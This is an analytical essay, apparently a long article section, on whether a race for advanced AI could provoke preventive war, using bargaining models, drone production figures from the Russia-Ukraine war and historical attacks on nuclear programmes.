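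On this evidence, Gubrud was too quick to assume that a huge buildup must favour attack. But even if it favoured defence, mingling the two sides' forces would still be dangerous. Garfinkel and Dafoe deliberately treat the advantage of striking first as a separate matter, and their invasion model relies on a front line that the defender can fill. Forces scattered through the same stretch of ocean have no front line, and neither side can fight from behind cover, as a defender usually can.

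There is also some dispute about whether easier attack makes states worse off. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence is much easier, and worst when attack has a moderate advantage, because they then need large arsenals to deter each other and any war is large. When attack is very easy, wars are likely but tend to be smaller, quicker and less damaging. That last result seems hard to apply to self-replicating factories, because if weapons cost almost nothing, a war could be both likely and enormous.

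History offers limited guidance on this question. Some people argue that the balance between offense and defense rarely changes, since death rates in war show no clear long-term trend. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* replies that deaths in conflict don't measure this balance. Easier conquest might even reduce deaths, if weaker states surrendered sooner.

### Distance, nuclear weapons and slower growth

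Keeping the two states' forces far apart would help a good deal. A missile travelling at three kilometres a second needs more than five minutes to cover 1,000 kilometres, ample time for an automated force to respond. Hiding the forces would help too, because an attacker would have to find them first. Gubrud thought small, numerous machines would survive better than anything as large as a submarine. He also thought distant settlements in space might one day be beyond the reach of a first strike, but he expected states to fight over territory in space long before then.

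Nuclear weapons are a bigger problem for Gubrud's argument. He wrote that a confrontation could be unstable "in the absence of a 'balance of terror'", and he accepted that large nuclear arsenals ought to deter an attack. As long as both states can retaliate, destroying the other's fleet and satellites doesn't make the attacker safe. Gubrud worried that a commander might wrongly expect the fighting to stay at sea or in space. That fear is reasonable, but it doesn't support his conclusion that deterrence "will become obsolete". New weapons would first have to take away the ability to retaliate, which looks very hard against a large and varied arsenal.

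His own historical example is also better evidence that the arrival of a new weapon is dangerous than that two states armed with it can never live in peace. The Cuban missile crisis brought the superpowers close to nuclear war in 1962, thirteen years after the first Soviet atomic test, when ballistic missiles had already cut the warning of an attack to minutes. Over the next three decades both sides kept improving their missiles, yet they came to accept that neither could win a nuclear war.

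Slow growth would remove most of the reason to rush to build weapons. If an automated industry doubled its output of weapons every year, a state that took a month to notice its rival's buildup would be about 6% behind. Even under the square law, the leader would lose two-thirds of its force winning the war. The trailing state would also have time to ask questions, consult its allies and start building.

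The danger from mingled forces doesn't depend on how quickly states build them up. If two states took ten years to fill low orbit with armed satellites, the satellites would be just as close together as if they had done it in a day. This part of Gubrud's argument therefore applies most readily to a world with very capable AI and no assemblers.

### How close are today's drones?

The closest thing to such a buildup today is the mass production of drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine. Struck-Feshchenko (2026) reports in *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year* that Ukraine is aiming for 20 million, although people doubted President Zelensky when he first promised one million. Most are first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers into a target using video from an onboard camera.

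In September 2025, Russia was making more than 50,000 drones a month of one model, the KVN, according to Сухоруков (2025), in *Более 50 тыс. дронов КВН производится в России каждый месяц*. In 2026, Deputy Prime Minister Denis Manturov said Russia could make more than 15,000 FPV drones a day, or nearly 5.5 million a year, as vg-news.ru reports in *Запад напуган объемом выпуска российских FPV-дронов по 15 000 аппаратов в день*. He added that in 2023 Russia took a month to make as many as it can now make in a day.

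Both governments have reasons to exaggerate, but if Russia's reported thirtyfold increase is accurate, its output doubled about every six or seven months, much faster than production of industrial robots has grown. If two states both grew at that rate, the one with a six-month lead would produce nearly twice as much as the other.

Larger drones have multiplied more slowly. According to UNITED24 Media's *How Did Russia Go From Testing Jet Drones to Producing 3,000*, Russia took about two and a half years to go from experimental jet drones to producing 3,000 a month. Gubrud imagined a complete buildup in a day. Vivdych (2026), in *Russia's secret drone math*, reports on leaked plans for a carbon-fibre plant that could raise Russia's output of Shahed-type attack drones by 78%, but not until 2029.

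So drones meet Gubrud's condition that weapons be cheap and made in huge numbers, but not his condition that factories copy themselves. Production also still depends on people. Russia's industry minister said in July 2026 that arms plants were working three or four shifts a day, according to Lenta.ru's *Российский министр рассказал о выпуске миллионов беспилотников* (2026). CSIS (2026), a Washington think tank, says Russia relies on commercial electronics from China, so even a fully automated Russian factory could not make a whole drone on its own.

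A wartime stock of attack drones also doesn't grow the way Gubrud's arsenals would, because each drone destroys itself when it hits. *Russia replaces its missiles as fast as it fires them* (Katola, 2026) cites a Ukrainian intelligence estimate that Russia ordered more than 100,000 drones this year to exhaust Ukraine's air defences. This resembles Garfinkel and Dafoe's missile case, in which larger numbers on both sides favour the attacker.

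The evidence on monopoly supports Gubrud. Iran designed the Shahed, Russia began making its own version after acquiring the design in 2022, and both China and the United States now have copies. CSIS found that Russia has since adapted the drone within weeks as Ukrainian defences changed. According to РБК-Україна's *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів*, the number of drones has also forced Russia to change its ground assaults, which troops used to make in groups of 30 to 50.

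Drones also partly meet the condition that opposing forces be mingled. Near the front, each side's drones are within minutes of the other's troops. In June 2025, Ukraine launched more than a hundred drones from trucks it had hidden deep inside Russia and hit bombers at several air bases, a crude version of the infiltration that Gubrud feared. But Ukraine and Russia were already in the fourth year of a full-scale war, and no two states at peace yet keep millions of armed drones within reach of each other.

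Autonomy could bring his scenario closer without any change in manufacturing. Most FPV drones still need a pilot, including the Russian model made at 50,000 a month, which trails a fibre-optic cable to protect its control link from jamming. Striking ten thousand targets at the same moment would therefore take about ten thousand trained pilots. If drones could find and attack targets by themselves, a handful of people could order such a strike.

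## Why might a state attack before a rival's breakthrough arrives?

A state that expects a rival to overtake it has a reason to fight while it can still win. But the rival wants to avoid war, especially before its new technology is ready, and could offer money, territory or influence to keep the peace. An explanation of preventive attack therefore has to show why the two governments can't reach such a deal.

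James Fearon posed the problem in this form in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), thirty years before he wrote about AGI and nuclear weapons. The paper starts from the fact that war is costly for both sides, so there should be some deal that both prefer to fighting. Suppose two states dispute land worth 100, each has an even chance of winning all of it, and a war would destroy a fifth of its value. Each can expect 40 from fighting, so both would do better to split the land in half, for 50 each.

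*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) shows that this holds even when one side is much stronger. If the stronger state has a 90% chance of winning, it can expect 72 from a war and the weaker state can expect 8. The weaker state does better by giving up 72 and keeping 28. However much it must concede, it keeps the 20 that war would have destroyed.

Fearon finds only two convincing reasons why rational states might fight. The first is private information. Each side knows things about its own strength and determination that the other doesn't, and has a reason to bluff, so they may misjudge what the other would accept. The second is the commitment problem. Both sides would prefer a certain deal to war, but one of them would later gain by breaking it, and no world government can make it keep its word.

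Fearon argues that preventive war comes from the commitment problem. A rival that is growing stronger can promise to go on sharing what it has, but it will later be strong enough to ignore that promise. If the promise could be trusted, the rival's growing strength would not by itself cause a war.

His theory deliberately leaves out irrational leaders and leaders who start wars whose harms fall on other people, although he thinks the second group matters a great deal in practice. A dictator who would survive a war in a bunker but would not survive a foreign takeover might attack even if the country would be better off waiting.

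### A worked example

Suppose two states share a stream of benefits, such as territory, trade or influence, worth 1 in every period. Both value each period's benefits at 90% of the previous period's, so the whole stream is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, or 10 in total. One state, the rising state, will make a breakthrough next period. The other, the declining state, has a 60% chance of winning a war for the whole stream if it attacks now, but only a 10% chance after the breakthrough. Fighting a war reduces its payoff by c.

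War now is worth 0.6 × 10 − c, or 6 − c, to the declining state.

To prevent that war, the rising state can offer at most the entire stream for this period, worth 1. After the breakthrough, it needs to offer only as much as the declining state could then expect from fighting. That is 1 − c, or nothing if c is more than 1. The best peace the declining state can hope for is therefore worth:

1 + 0.9 × max(0, 1 − c)

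Comparing the two, war pays whenever c is less than 5, which is half the value of everything in dispute.

If c is 2, for example, war is worth 4 to the declining state and peace is worth only 1. Yet both states would prefer some deals to war. A permanent 45% share of the stream would be worth 4.5 to the declining state and leave the rising state with 5.5, while fighting would get the rising state no more than 4. But once the rising state has its breakthrough, it has no reason to keep sharing. It can stop without attacking anyone, because its rival is now too weak to enforce the deal.

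The rising state might try to avoid the war by compensating its rival in advance, and would gladly hand over four or five periods' worth of benefits at once. This can work in ordinary disputes, but a state with a decisive strategic advantage could take back almost anything it had given away.

Powell stresses that the shift in power has to be both large and rapid to cause war. Suppose the declining state's chance of winning fell from 60% to 10% in ten equal steps instead of one. With c, the loss from fighting, at 2, war now is still worth 4 to the declining state. If it waits a period, it has a 55% chance of winning and war is worth 3.5, so the rising state must go on offering it a deal at least that good. Peace is therefore worth up to 1 + 0.9 × 3.5, or 4.15, slightly more than war. The declining state would prefer war only if c were below 0.5. The rising state can compensate it for a small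 loss of power by handing over one period's benefits, but not for a large one.

### First strikes, chips and the price of peace

Powell finds the same mechanism behind wars that start because attacking first is an advantage. Suppose whichever side strikes first has a 70% chance of winning the whole stream. Each side could then expect 7 − c from striking first, so a deal would have to give out 14 − 2c to remove the temptation from both. That is more than the 10 available if c is below 2. An even split would give each side 5, while a war that either side was equally likely to start would be worth only 5 − c to each. Both would be better off with the split, but neither can be trusted to keep to it, because each would gain by striking first. The mingled forces that Gubrud imagined at sea and in orbit would create this sort of temptation.

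The mechanism also appears when states bargain over something that is itself a source of power, because whoever gives way will be in a weaker position next time. Powell's examples include the fate of Czechoslovakia in 1938 and the Golan Heights in 1967.

Advanced computer chips fit this description, because if the United States tried to reassure China by selling it more of them, it would also help China build stronger AI and make larger demands later. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to turn into war.

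Powell separately argues that a state might attack because deterring its rival is too expensive. If a state has to spend 0.3 in every period on deterrence, it will spend 3 in all, so it might prefer a war that cost 2 and was sure to end the rivalry. Few wars are sure to do that. But even without a breakthrough, an arms race between automated industries could make war more tempting if each side had to spend more and more just to keep up.

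### How sure does the attacker have to be?

So far, the declining state has known for certain that the breakthrough was coming. Suppose instead that it believes the breakthrough is real with probability r. If the alarm is false, the balance of power stays the same, and the declining state can still get a deal worth 6 − c next period.

With c at 2, war now is worth 4. Peace is worth 1 this period, plus 0.9 × 4 if the alarm was false:

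1 + 3.6 × (1 − r)

This is less than 4 if r is above one in six, or about 17%. The table gives the threshold for other costs.

| Cost of war (c) | Value of war now | Value of peace if the breakthrough is certain | Belief above which war pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 1.9 | 9% |
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 11% |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 17% |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 26% |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 44% |
| 5 or more | 1 or less | 1 | war never pays |

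A state that expected moderate losses from a war might therefore attack even if it thought the breakthrough was probably not real. If it saw just over a 17% chance that the breakthrough was real, it would consider the war about five times as likely to be needless as necessary. It would act on weaker evidence if it expected smaller losses.

*Known Unknowns* (2014), by Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, models a state deciding whether to build up its arms. If its rival would see the build-up, the threat of attack deters the state and peace holds. If the state can hide the programme, it may gamble on finishing before anyone notices, and its rival may attack on ambiguous evidence. Debs and Monteiro found that the more effective preventive wars are, the more likely states are to launch them against countries that aren't arming. Their main example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003.

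AI fits this model less well than a secret weapons programme does. Companies develop AI mainly to make money, so a government can't easily prove its peaceful intentions by having no AI, and the threat of attack may not deter firms that don't think they are building weapons.

Doubt can also prevent war. Patell and Guest list three things that America's adversaries might be unsure of: whether AI can give anyone a decisive advantage, whether the United States is on course to get it, and whether the United States would want to use it to threaten their survival. If an adversary gave each of these a 50% chance of being true, assuming the ones before it were true, it would put the probability of all three at 12.5%, which is below the 17% threshold for a war that costs 2. At 60% each, the combined probability is nearly 22%, and war would be the better choice. For war to be the better choice at a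 cost of 4, the adversary would have to be more than 75% sure of each.

Sarah Kreps, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues that contains Fearon's essay on AGI, argues that the greatest danger is a long, ambiguous period before AGI arrives, when states may miscalculate. She thinks a faster and more open race might be more stable. Miles Brundage, in the same volume, thinks speed is itself dangerous, because companies and governments in a hurry cut corners on safety and security.

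In the worked example, Kreps's remedy of openness can make war more or less likely, depending on the declining state's initial belief. Suppose war does 2 units of damage and the state thinks there is a 30% chance that the breakthrough is real. It will attack if it can't find out the truth first. Openness would prevent most of these wars, because the state would attack only in the 30% of cases where the breakthrough was real. But if its initial estimate is 10%, it will stay at peace unless it learns that the breakthrough is real, so openness would lead to war in 10% of cases.

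In Powell's account of the 1930s, Britain was at first very unsure what Hitler wanted and made concessions partly in the hope of satisfying him. As it learned more, it became readier to fight because it realized it couldn't accept his demands. Better intelligence about a rival's AI would prevent wars that start from a mistake, but not a war over a breakthrough that really was coming.

### What retaliation and delay do to the motive

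In the example, the declining state gains nothing by attacking once c reaches 5, however sure it is that the breakthrough will come. The damage to a great power from a nuclear war would almost certainly exceed half the value of whatever was in dispute, so a rational government would not attack if retaliation were certain.

A government that hopes to avoid retaliation is a harder case. Suppose a war causes a loss of 1 if it stays conventional, but has a probability q of turning nuclear and causing a further loss of N. Attacking is then worthwhile if q × N is less than 4. The attacker can accept a nuclear risk of up to 4% if N is 100, which is ten times the value of everything in dispute, and up to 40% if N is only 10.

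That second number looks absurdly low for a nuclear war over trade or a border, but a government that expected its rival to destroy it anyway might judge it differently, since it would be comparing a risk of destruction now with near-certain destruction later. The decision to attack therefore depends heavily on what the declining state thinks its rival would do with a decisive advantage. The gamble might seem justified if the state expected to lose the whole country, but not if it expected only to lose influence in Asia.

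Nuclear weapons also make waiting less frightening. As Fearon argues in Kreps and colleagues, even a state with enormous advantages from AGI couldn't safely invade a rival that could still retaliate. The declining state might then keep a good part of the stream after the breakthrough, whatever its chances in a conventional war. If it could still get a deal worth 4, peace would be worth 1 + 3.6, or 4.6, and it would no longer have a motive for a war costing 2.

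When both sides have nuclear weapons, it is more dangerous for a declining state to attack and safer for it to wait. But waiting is safer only for as long as the state expects to keep its own deterrent. A breakthrough that threatened to disarm it would remove that safety, while attacking would remain extremely dangerous because the rival would still have nuclear weapons.

An attack that only delays the breakthrough is also worth much less than one that prevents it. Even if the rising state hands over the whole stream in the meantime, one extra period before the breakthrough gains the declining state at most 0.9, two at most 1.7 and three at most 2.4, because later periods are worth less than earlier ones. An attack that loses the declining state 2 would have to delay the breakthrough by at least three periods to be worthwhile.

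Delay is more valuable if the attacker can use the time to catch up, since the attacker might then avoid the breakthrough's effects altogether. It is less valuable if the attack makes a rival seek revenge when it might otherwise have shown restraint. Sabotage that took very few resources could be worthwhile even if it gained only a few weeks, provided that the victim didn't find out who was responsible or didn't think the sabotage was worth a war.

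### What would make AGI a likely cause of war?

The commitment problem would be especially bad with AGI. Patell and Guest divide it into the power shift problem and the type shift problem.

A large shift in power can make promises unreliable, because a penalty for breaking a promise works only if it is larger than the gain from breaking it. An American president might risk the country's reputation by publicly promising not to threaten China's survival, but the gains from dominance might be so large that a damaged reputation seemed trivial. Governments also keep promises partly because they will need each other's cooperation later, and a country that could impose its will on all the others might not need it.

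The type shift problem is that a government's intentions can change. A later president might not share the intentions of the one who made the promise, and even the same president might become more ambitious once dominance was within reach. China would have to trust people who had never held so much power, including some who weren't yet in office.

Burdette and Demelash, of the research organization RAND, looked at how these pressures might work in practice. A later version of their study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, kept the conclusion that war is unlikely. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders, quotes its four main variables:

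1. what the expected shift in power looks like
2. how well the different kinds of preventive action would work
3. how much they would cost
4. whether leaders think that conflict with the rival is inevitable

The worked example includes the first three of RAND's variables but assumes the fourth, because its rising state always takes everything it can. Not all real states treat each other this way. France would probably fall further behind the United States if an American company built AGI, but it has little reason to bomb American data centres, because it doesn't expect the United States to use the advantage to destroy France. RAND's fourth variable includes fear of invasion, but leaders may also think conflict is inevitable because they expect the stronger rival to make unacceptable demands.

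According to the RAND study, the risk of attack is highest if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they expect rapid change and a lasting advantage for whoever develops AGI first. The risk is lower if AI spreads slowly through the economy and armed forces, because states have time to catch up. This matches Powell's condition that the shift in power be large and rapid.

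The slow conversion of AI into military power makes dominance harder and war less likely. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, points out that a state with AGI would still have to apply it to particular tasks at a reasonable cost, and that this might sometimes be unworkable. A government that watched its rival struggle to use AGI might decide that it had several years to respond. By contrast, a model that could suddenly find most of a country's missile launchers in existing satellite data would leave that country almost no time to respond.

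Rendall and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that states would start a preventive war over AI. Politicians are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction while it remains theoretical. An attack might not eliminate the rival's programme. And the two leading countries in AI both have nuclear weapons, so it is hard to imagine either going to war to stop research that looks harmless.

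They think this could change if one side's leading AIs were visibly in an intelligence explosion, with each generation quickly building a better one. They note that the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. The comparison only partly supports their case, because the missiles in Cuba were nuclear weapons that American spy planes had photographed, and President Kennedy chose a naval blockade over an air strike. A government would have less visible evidence of an AI project, although reports of a sudden acceleration could still alarm it.

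### Attacking to keep a monopoly

Burdette and Demelash also found that a state is more likely to start a preventive war to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to keep a rival from gaining one. The leader may therefore be more likely to attack than the state that is falling behind.

The worked example suggests why. Suppose the rising state has made its breakthrough and would now win a war 90% of the time, but its rival will catch up next period and reduce that chance to 40%. It is now the declining state. War now is worth 9 − c to it, where c is the cost of fighting, and if c is 4 or more, the best peace is worth only 1. It therefore gains from attacking whenever c is below 8, while the state that feared the breakthrough gained only if c was below 5.

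A state with a monopoly on the new technology would be attacking a weak opponent, and its own losses would probably be lower because the technology would help it fight. It would also have much less doubt about what the technology could do, having used it. A state that fears a rival's breakthrough has to attack a strong opponent on the basis of a forecast.

In *Arms Diffusion and War* (2012), Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe found that when one side already has a new weapon, war is more likely if the rival's acquisition of it would cause a large, likely and durable shift in power. They also found that when neither side has the weapon, war is more likely if both expect whichever gets it first to start a war anyway, because fear of that later war can lead one side to attack before either has the weapon.

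A short American lead would reassure a declining state only if that state also believed that the United States would let the lead end without using it. Patell and Guest suggest that America's adversaries might be less desperate if they thought an American advantage would be temporary. In the worked example, with c at 2, a breakthrough that gave the rising state only one period of superiority would raise the declining state's value of peace to 1 + 0.81 × 4, or 4.24, slightly more than the 4 it could expect from war. But a state that knows its superiority is temporary has the strongest reason to use it quickly.

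The leading state might have good reasons not to attack. A democracy might be reluctant, as Gubrud expected, because its public would have to accept an unprovoked war against a currently weaker rival. If the rival had a reliable second-strike capability, the damage from nuclear retaliation would still be too great to accept. A state with a monopoly on advanced AI could more easily attack an AI programme in a country without nuclear weapons, or use its superior AI to sabotage a nuclear-armed rival without an open war.

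Estimates of the overall danger vary widely. Patell and Guest put Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end and Burdette and Demelash at the low end. *Six ways AI could cause the next big war, and why it probably won't*, a 2025 article by Burdette and three RAND colleagues in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, is similarly sceptical. The LessWrong post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's two explanations to superintelligence and concludes that the risk of war is significant, mainly because of the commitment problem.

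*The Manhattan Trap* also warns of a serious danger of war, but its argument assumes that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first. If so, the reasons for the United States to race are also reasons for its rivals to fear it. This is a good reply to people who think the United States should race because the winner will dominate everyone else, since they can't easily assume that American leaders understand the stakes and Chinese leaders don't.

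RAND agrees in its study that war becomes more likely if leaders hold these beliefs, but still judges war unlikely. Much of the disagreement is therefore probably about what leaders believe, or will come to believe, and about how much nuclear weapons would restrain leaders who held these beliefs.

### When the belief is false

In the worked example, the declining state acts on r, its own belief about the breakthrough, so it will attack just as readily even if the superweapon is impossible to build. The RAND analyst Karl Mueller makes the same point about AGI in Kreps and colleagues.

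The rival would have difficulty proving that the fear was groundless. Inviting foreign inspectors into an AI laboratory could expose valuable secrets, and a country that was close to a breakthrough would deny it just as firmly as one that wasn't. This adds Fearon's problem of private information to the commitment problem.

Rendall and colleagues add that nobody can count AI like planes or missiles, and that measurements of what it can do are imprecise. Two governments could look at the same evidence and disagree about which was stronger. One could also enter a crisis without knowing that the other had already broken into its computer networks, and both might then expect to win.

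The people building and promoting AI may make these fears worse. Developers attract investors and staff by predicting that their systems will soon outperform people at nearly everything. Politicians win support for AI programmes by describing AI development as a race the country must not lose. In 2024, a US congressional commission on China recommended developing AGI through a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Rendall and colleagues report that President Trump has written "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" A Chinese official could reasonably take such statements as evidence that the technology is decisive and that the United States means to use it.

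Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, argue that the expectation of an overwhelming and lasting advantage drives an all-out race. A false expectation could do this as well as a true one, and it might be even more dangerous, because a government that attacked over an imaginary breakthrough would suffer all the harm of a war and prevent nothing.

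Leaders can also underestimate the chance of a breakthrough. Delaney reports that influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that today's kind of AI will lead to superintelligence. This scepticism makes an early attack less likely. But Delaney expects China to follow American progress closely, helped by weak security at American AI projects, so its leaders might change their minds quickly if the evidence changed.

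People who advise governments on AI face a dilemma, as Clark points out. If they persuade leaders that AGI will transform the balance of power, they may make a preventive attack more likely. If they say little, leaders may stay calm for longer but then find out suddenly, perhaps during a crisis. A government with years to think about a rival's progress could move its missiles, build up its own AI industry or negotiate, but one that found out in a week would have far fewer options and might see an attack as the only one that could still make a difference.

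## What have states done when a rival was about to gain a new weapon?

No government has yet started a war to stop a rival's AI. The closest precedent is the atomic bomb, which governments also expected to change the balance of power. Some bombed an enemy's nuclear programme, and others planned to but held back.

### How often do states attack?

Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, searched for every case from 1941 to 2000 in which one state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. They began the project in 2007, after Israel bombed a reactor in Syria, as they explain on Good Authority. Their cases include raids during wars, surprise attacks in peacetime and plans that governments dropped. The dropped plans are especially useful because a list of attacks alone can't show what holds states back.

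The number of attacks on nuclear programmes depends on what counts as an attack. Sixteen raids on nuclear facilities took place between 1942 and 2007, most of them during wars started for other reasons. In an article for Lawfare, Doreen Horschig, who studies the use of force against nuclear programmes, counts 70 attacks since 1942 because she includes sabotage, cyberattacks and assassinations. Assassination was the most common method. Researchers at Georgia Tech found that at least four countries had captured, threatened, injured or killed scientists working on nine national programmes.

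Fuhrmann's later survey in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* also allows a rough count of how often countries held back. In seven pairs of countries, one attacked the other's nuclear sites, counting wartime allies as one attacker. In ten other pairs, people in one country considered or urged an attack that never happened. Fuhrmann wrote the survey before the strikes on Iran.

Fuhrmann and Kreps found that states are more likely to attack, or consider attacking, a country they have fought before, especially if it is authoritarian and has very different interests from theirs. In 2020, other researchers reran the study's code on its data and got the same estimate for the effect of past violent conflict. The estimate is nearly three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, but the true effect could be much smaller or larger.

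Their most surprising result, reported in a 2009 version of the paper, was that neither the prospect of military retaliation nor the fear of international condemnation seemed to deter attackers. But Fuhrmann and Kreps studied only targets that did not yet have nuclear weapons, so the result is weak evidence about whether deterrence would protect an AI project in the United States or China, which both have them. The histories of individual cases also suggest that leaders gave considerable weight to the consequences of an attack when they had to decide whether to launch one.

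### When states held back

The United States was the only country with atomic weapons from 1945 until August 1949, and some Americans wanted to use force to keep it that way. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, wrote in 1946 that a ruthlessly realistic country would destroy any unfriendly state's ability to make atomic weapons before that state became a threat. The British philosopher Bertrand Russell argued for threatening the Soviet Union with war if it refused international control of atomic energy.

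Calls for preventive war grew louder after the first Soviet test. In August 1950, the US Navy secretary, Francis Matthews, publicly proposed starting a war to compel cooperation for peace. The following month, the Air Force suspended General Orvil Anderson, the head of its war college, who had told a reporter that he could destroy Russia's "five A-bomb nests" in a week. President Truman rejected preventive war in a radio address, calling it "the weapon of dictators".

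Truman's moral objection was probably sincere, but there were also practical objections. The United States had only about nine atomic bombs in 1946 and about fifty in 1948. In May 1949, a military committee under General Hubert Harmon studied a plan to attack seventy Soviet cities. The committee expected the attack to cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30% to 40%, but not to make the Soviet Union surrender or stop its army from overrunning western Europe. American intelligence also knew little about where the Soviet bomb programme was. Officials thought they had time, too. In July 1949, the CIA still considered mid-1953 the most likely date for the first Soviet bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one the next month.

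In 1953, President Eisenhower again wondered, in a private memo, whether the United States had a duty to future generations to start a war at the best possible moment. His administration formally rejected preventive war in 1954, when the Soviet Union already had nuclear weapons.

The American atomic monopoly is the best historical test of the RAND finding that a state is more likely to fight to preserve a monopoly than to stop a rival from gaining one. The United States saw that its monopoly would end and did not attack. But the monopoly was not a decisive strategic advantage, and the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in 1948 despite it. A government with a much stronger weapon would have less reason to hold back than the United States did.

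The United States next worried about China getting the bomb. According to Fuhrmann, President Kennedy seriously considered force, including tactical nuclear weapons and saboteurs sent from Taiwan. In July 1963, Kennedy had his envoy in Moscow sound out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about joint action, but Khrushchev was not interested. A State Department planner then argued that a few Chinese bombs would hardly change the balance of power, and that an attack might miss sites the Americans didn't know about and would at best delay the Chinese program. In September 1964, President Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked attack, and China tested its first bomb a month later. The planner was right to worry about unknown sites, because American analysts had expected a plutonium bomb but China used enriched uranium. A raid on the reactor they were watching might have made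 no difference to the test.

Five years later the Soviet Union raised the idea of an attack. Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border in March 1969, and that August a Soviet diplomat asked an American official over lunch how Washington would react to a strike on China's nuclear facilities. The Americans gave no encouragement. China already had a small nuclear arsenal and an enormous army, and the two governments opened talks that autumn. Historians still disagree about whether the Soviet threat was real or a bluff to get China to negotiate.

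India came closer to attacking in the 1980s, when Prime Minister Indira Gandhi approved plans to bomb Pakistan's uranium enrichment plant at Kahuta. Her government called off the raid at the last minute. Pakistan was considering attacks on Indian nuclear sites at about the same time, so India could expect the same in return. Indian officials also feared that other countries would condemn them. Fuhrmann thinks a raid could well have led to war.

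In 1994, the United States considered bombing North Korea's nuclear complex at Yongbyon. William Perry, the defence secretary, later wrote that he and his colleagues "were prepared to risk a war to stop it". American commanders expected a war to cause about 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean military casualties in its first ninety days, and much of Seoul was within range of North Korean artillery. The United States and North Korea made a deal instead. It broke down in 2002, and North Korea tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

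### When states attacked

Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981. Prime Minister Menachem Begin said that Saddam Hussein would otherwise have built several bombs and that Israel "would have been lost". The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Iraq was busy fighting Iran and did not strike back. During the Gulf War ten years later, it fired missiles at Dimona, Israel's main nuclear site, but they missed.

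Israel claimed that the raid had set Iraq back by at least a decade, according to a USC Dornsife reassessment. Sceptics reply that the reactor was badly suited to making plutonium for weapons. France supplied its fuel and would probably have stopped if it had caught Iraq cheating. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, were also monitoring the site.

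The raid may also have made Saddam more determined to build a bomb. The American Conservative's *Attacking Iran All But Guarantees Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* cites the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's finding that a secret Iraqi programme to enrich uranium accelerated after the attack. By 1991, that programme had brought Iraq much closer to a bomb than its earlier work had suggested it would get.

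Iraq still had no bomb ten years after the raid, so Israel's claim was true in a sense. But the Gulf War and later inspections ended Iraq's secret programme, and without them Iraq might have built a bomb within a few years. The raid seems to have stopped a slow programme that inspectors could monitor, and Iraq put more effort into the secret one.

The 2007 attack on Syria was a clearer success. Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, first asked President George W. Bush to bomb the reactor that Syria was building at al-Kibar with North Korean help. Bush thought the mission would be easy but expected "severe blowback" from bombing a country without warning. Israel then bombed the reactor alone, before it was running, and did not officially admit it for years, which probably made it easier for Syria to do nothing. Syria bulldozed the site, did not retaliate and is not known to have built another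 reactor. Global Security Review calls the success limited, since nobody is certain how close Syria was to a bomb or whether it was trying to make one.

Israel and the United States began with covert action against Iran. Horschig's *A Turn to Nuclear Counterproliferation* describes an alleged Israeli campaign since 2007 that included the killing of nuclear scientists, drone attacks and a cyberattack with a computer worm called Stuxnet. The worm made uranium-enriching centrifuges at Natanz spin at damaging speeds. It probably broke about a thousand of roughly nine thousand, and Iran replaced them within months. American officials later blamed Iran for cyberattacks on American banks and Saudi Arabia's national oil company, but neither side went to war over the sabotage.

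Sabotage didn't stop Iran's nuclear programme and may sometimes have sped it up. After assassins killed the senior nuclear scientist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh in November 2020, Iran's parliament ordered more enrichment and less cooperation with inspectors. Days after an explosion at Natanz in April 2021, Iran began enriching uranium to 60%, close to the roughly 90% that weapons usually need. Other pressures also pushed Iran to enrich more, including, in Horschig's account, the American sanctions of 2018.

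Israel openly attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, the day after the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel said Iran was close to a bomb, although the US director of national intelligence had testified in March that Iran was not building one. The Israeli strikes hit nuclear sites and killed scientists, but Israel had no bombs that could reach the deeply buried plant at Fordow (CSIS, *Damage to Iran's Nuclear Program*). The United States joined in just over a week later and dropped 30,000-pound bombs on Fordow and Natanz.

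Estimates of the delay ranged from months to many years:

| Source of the estimate | Estimated effect on Iran's programme |
|---|---|
| President Trump | "Obliterated" |
| Israel, soon after the war | A delay of "many years" |
| US Defense Intelligence Agency, first assessment | Perhaps a delay of only a few months |
| Later US and Israeli intelligence reports | One or two to "several" years |

Gulf News' *What we know about the damage done to Iran's nuclear program* gives Israel's figure, and The Newsmen's *U.S. Strikes on Iran Left Nuclear Sites Intact* gives the first American assessment. The Algemeiner's *UN Nuclear Watchdog Believes Iran’s Enriched Uranium Survived War With Israel* gives the later range and reports that the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, believed the enriched uranium had survived. Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. A country that has lost its centrifuges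 but kept its uranium has lost the part of the process that takes longest to repeat, but it still has the results of years of enrichment.

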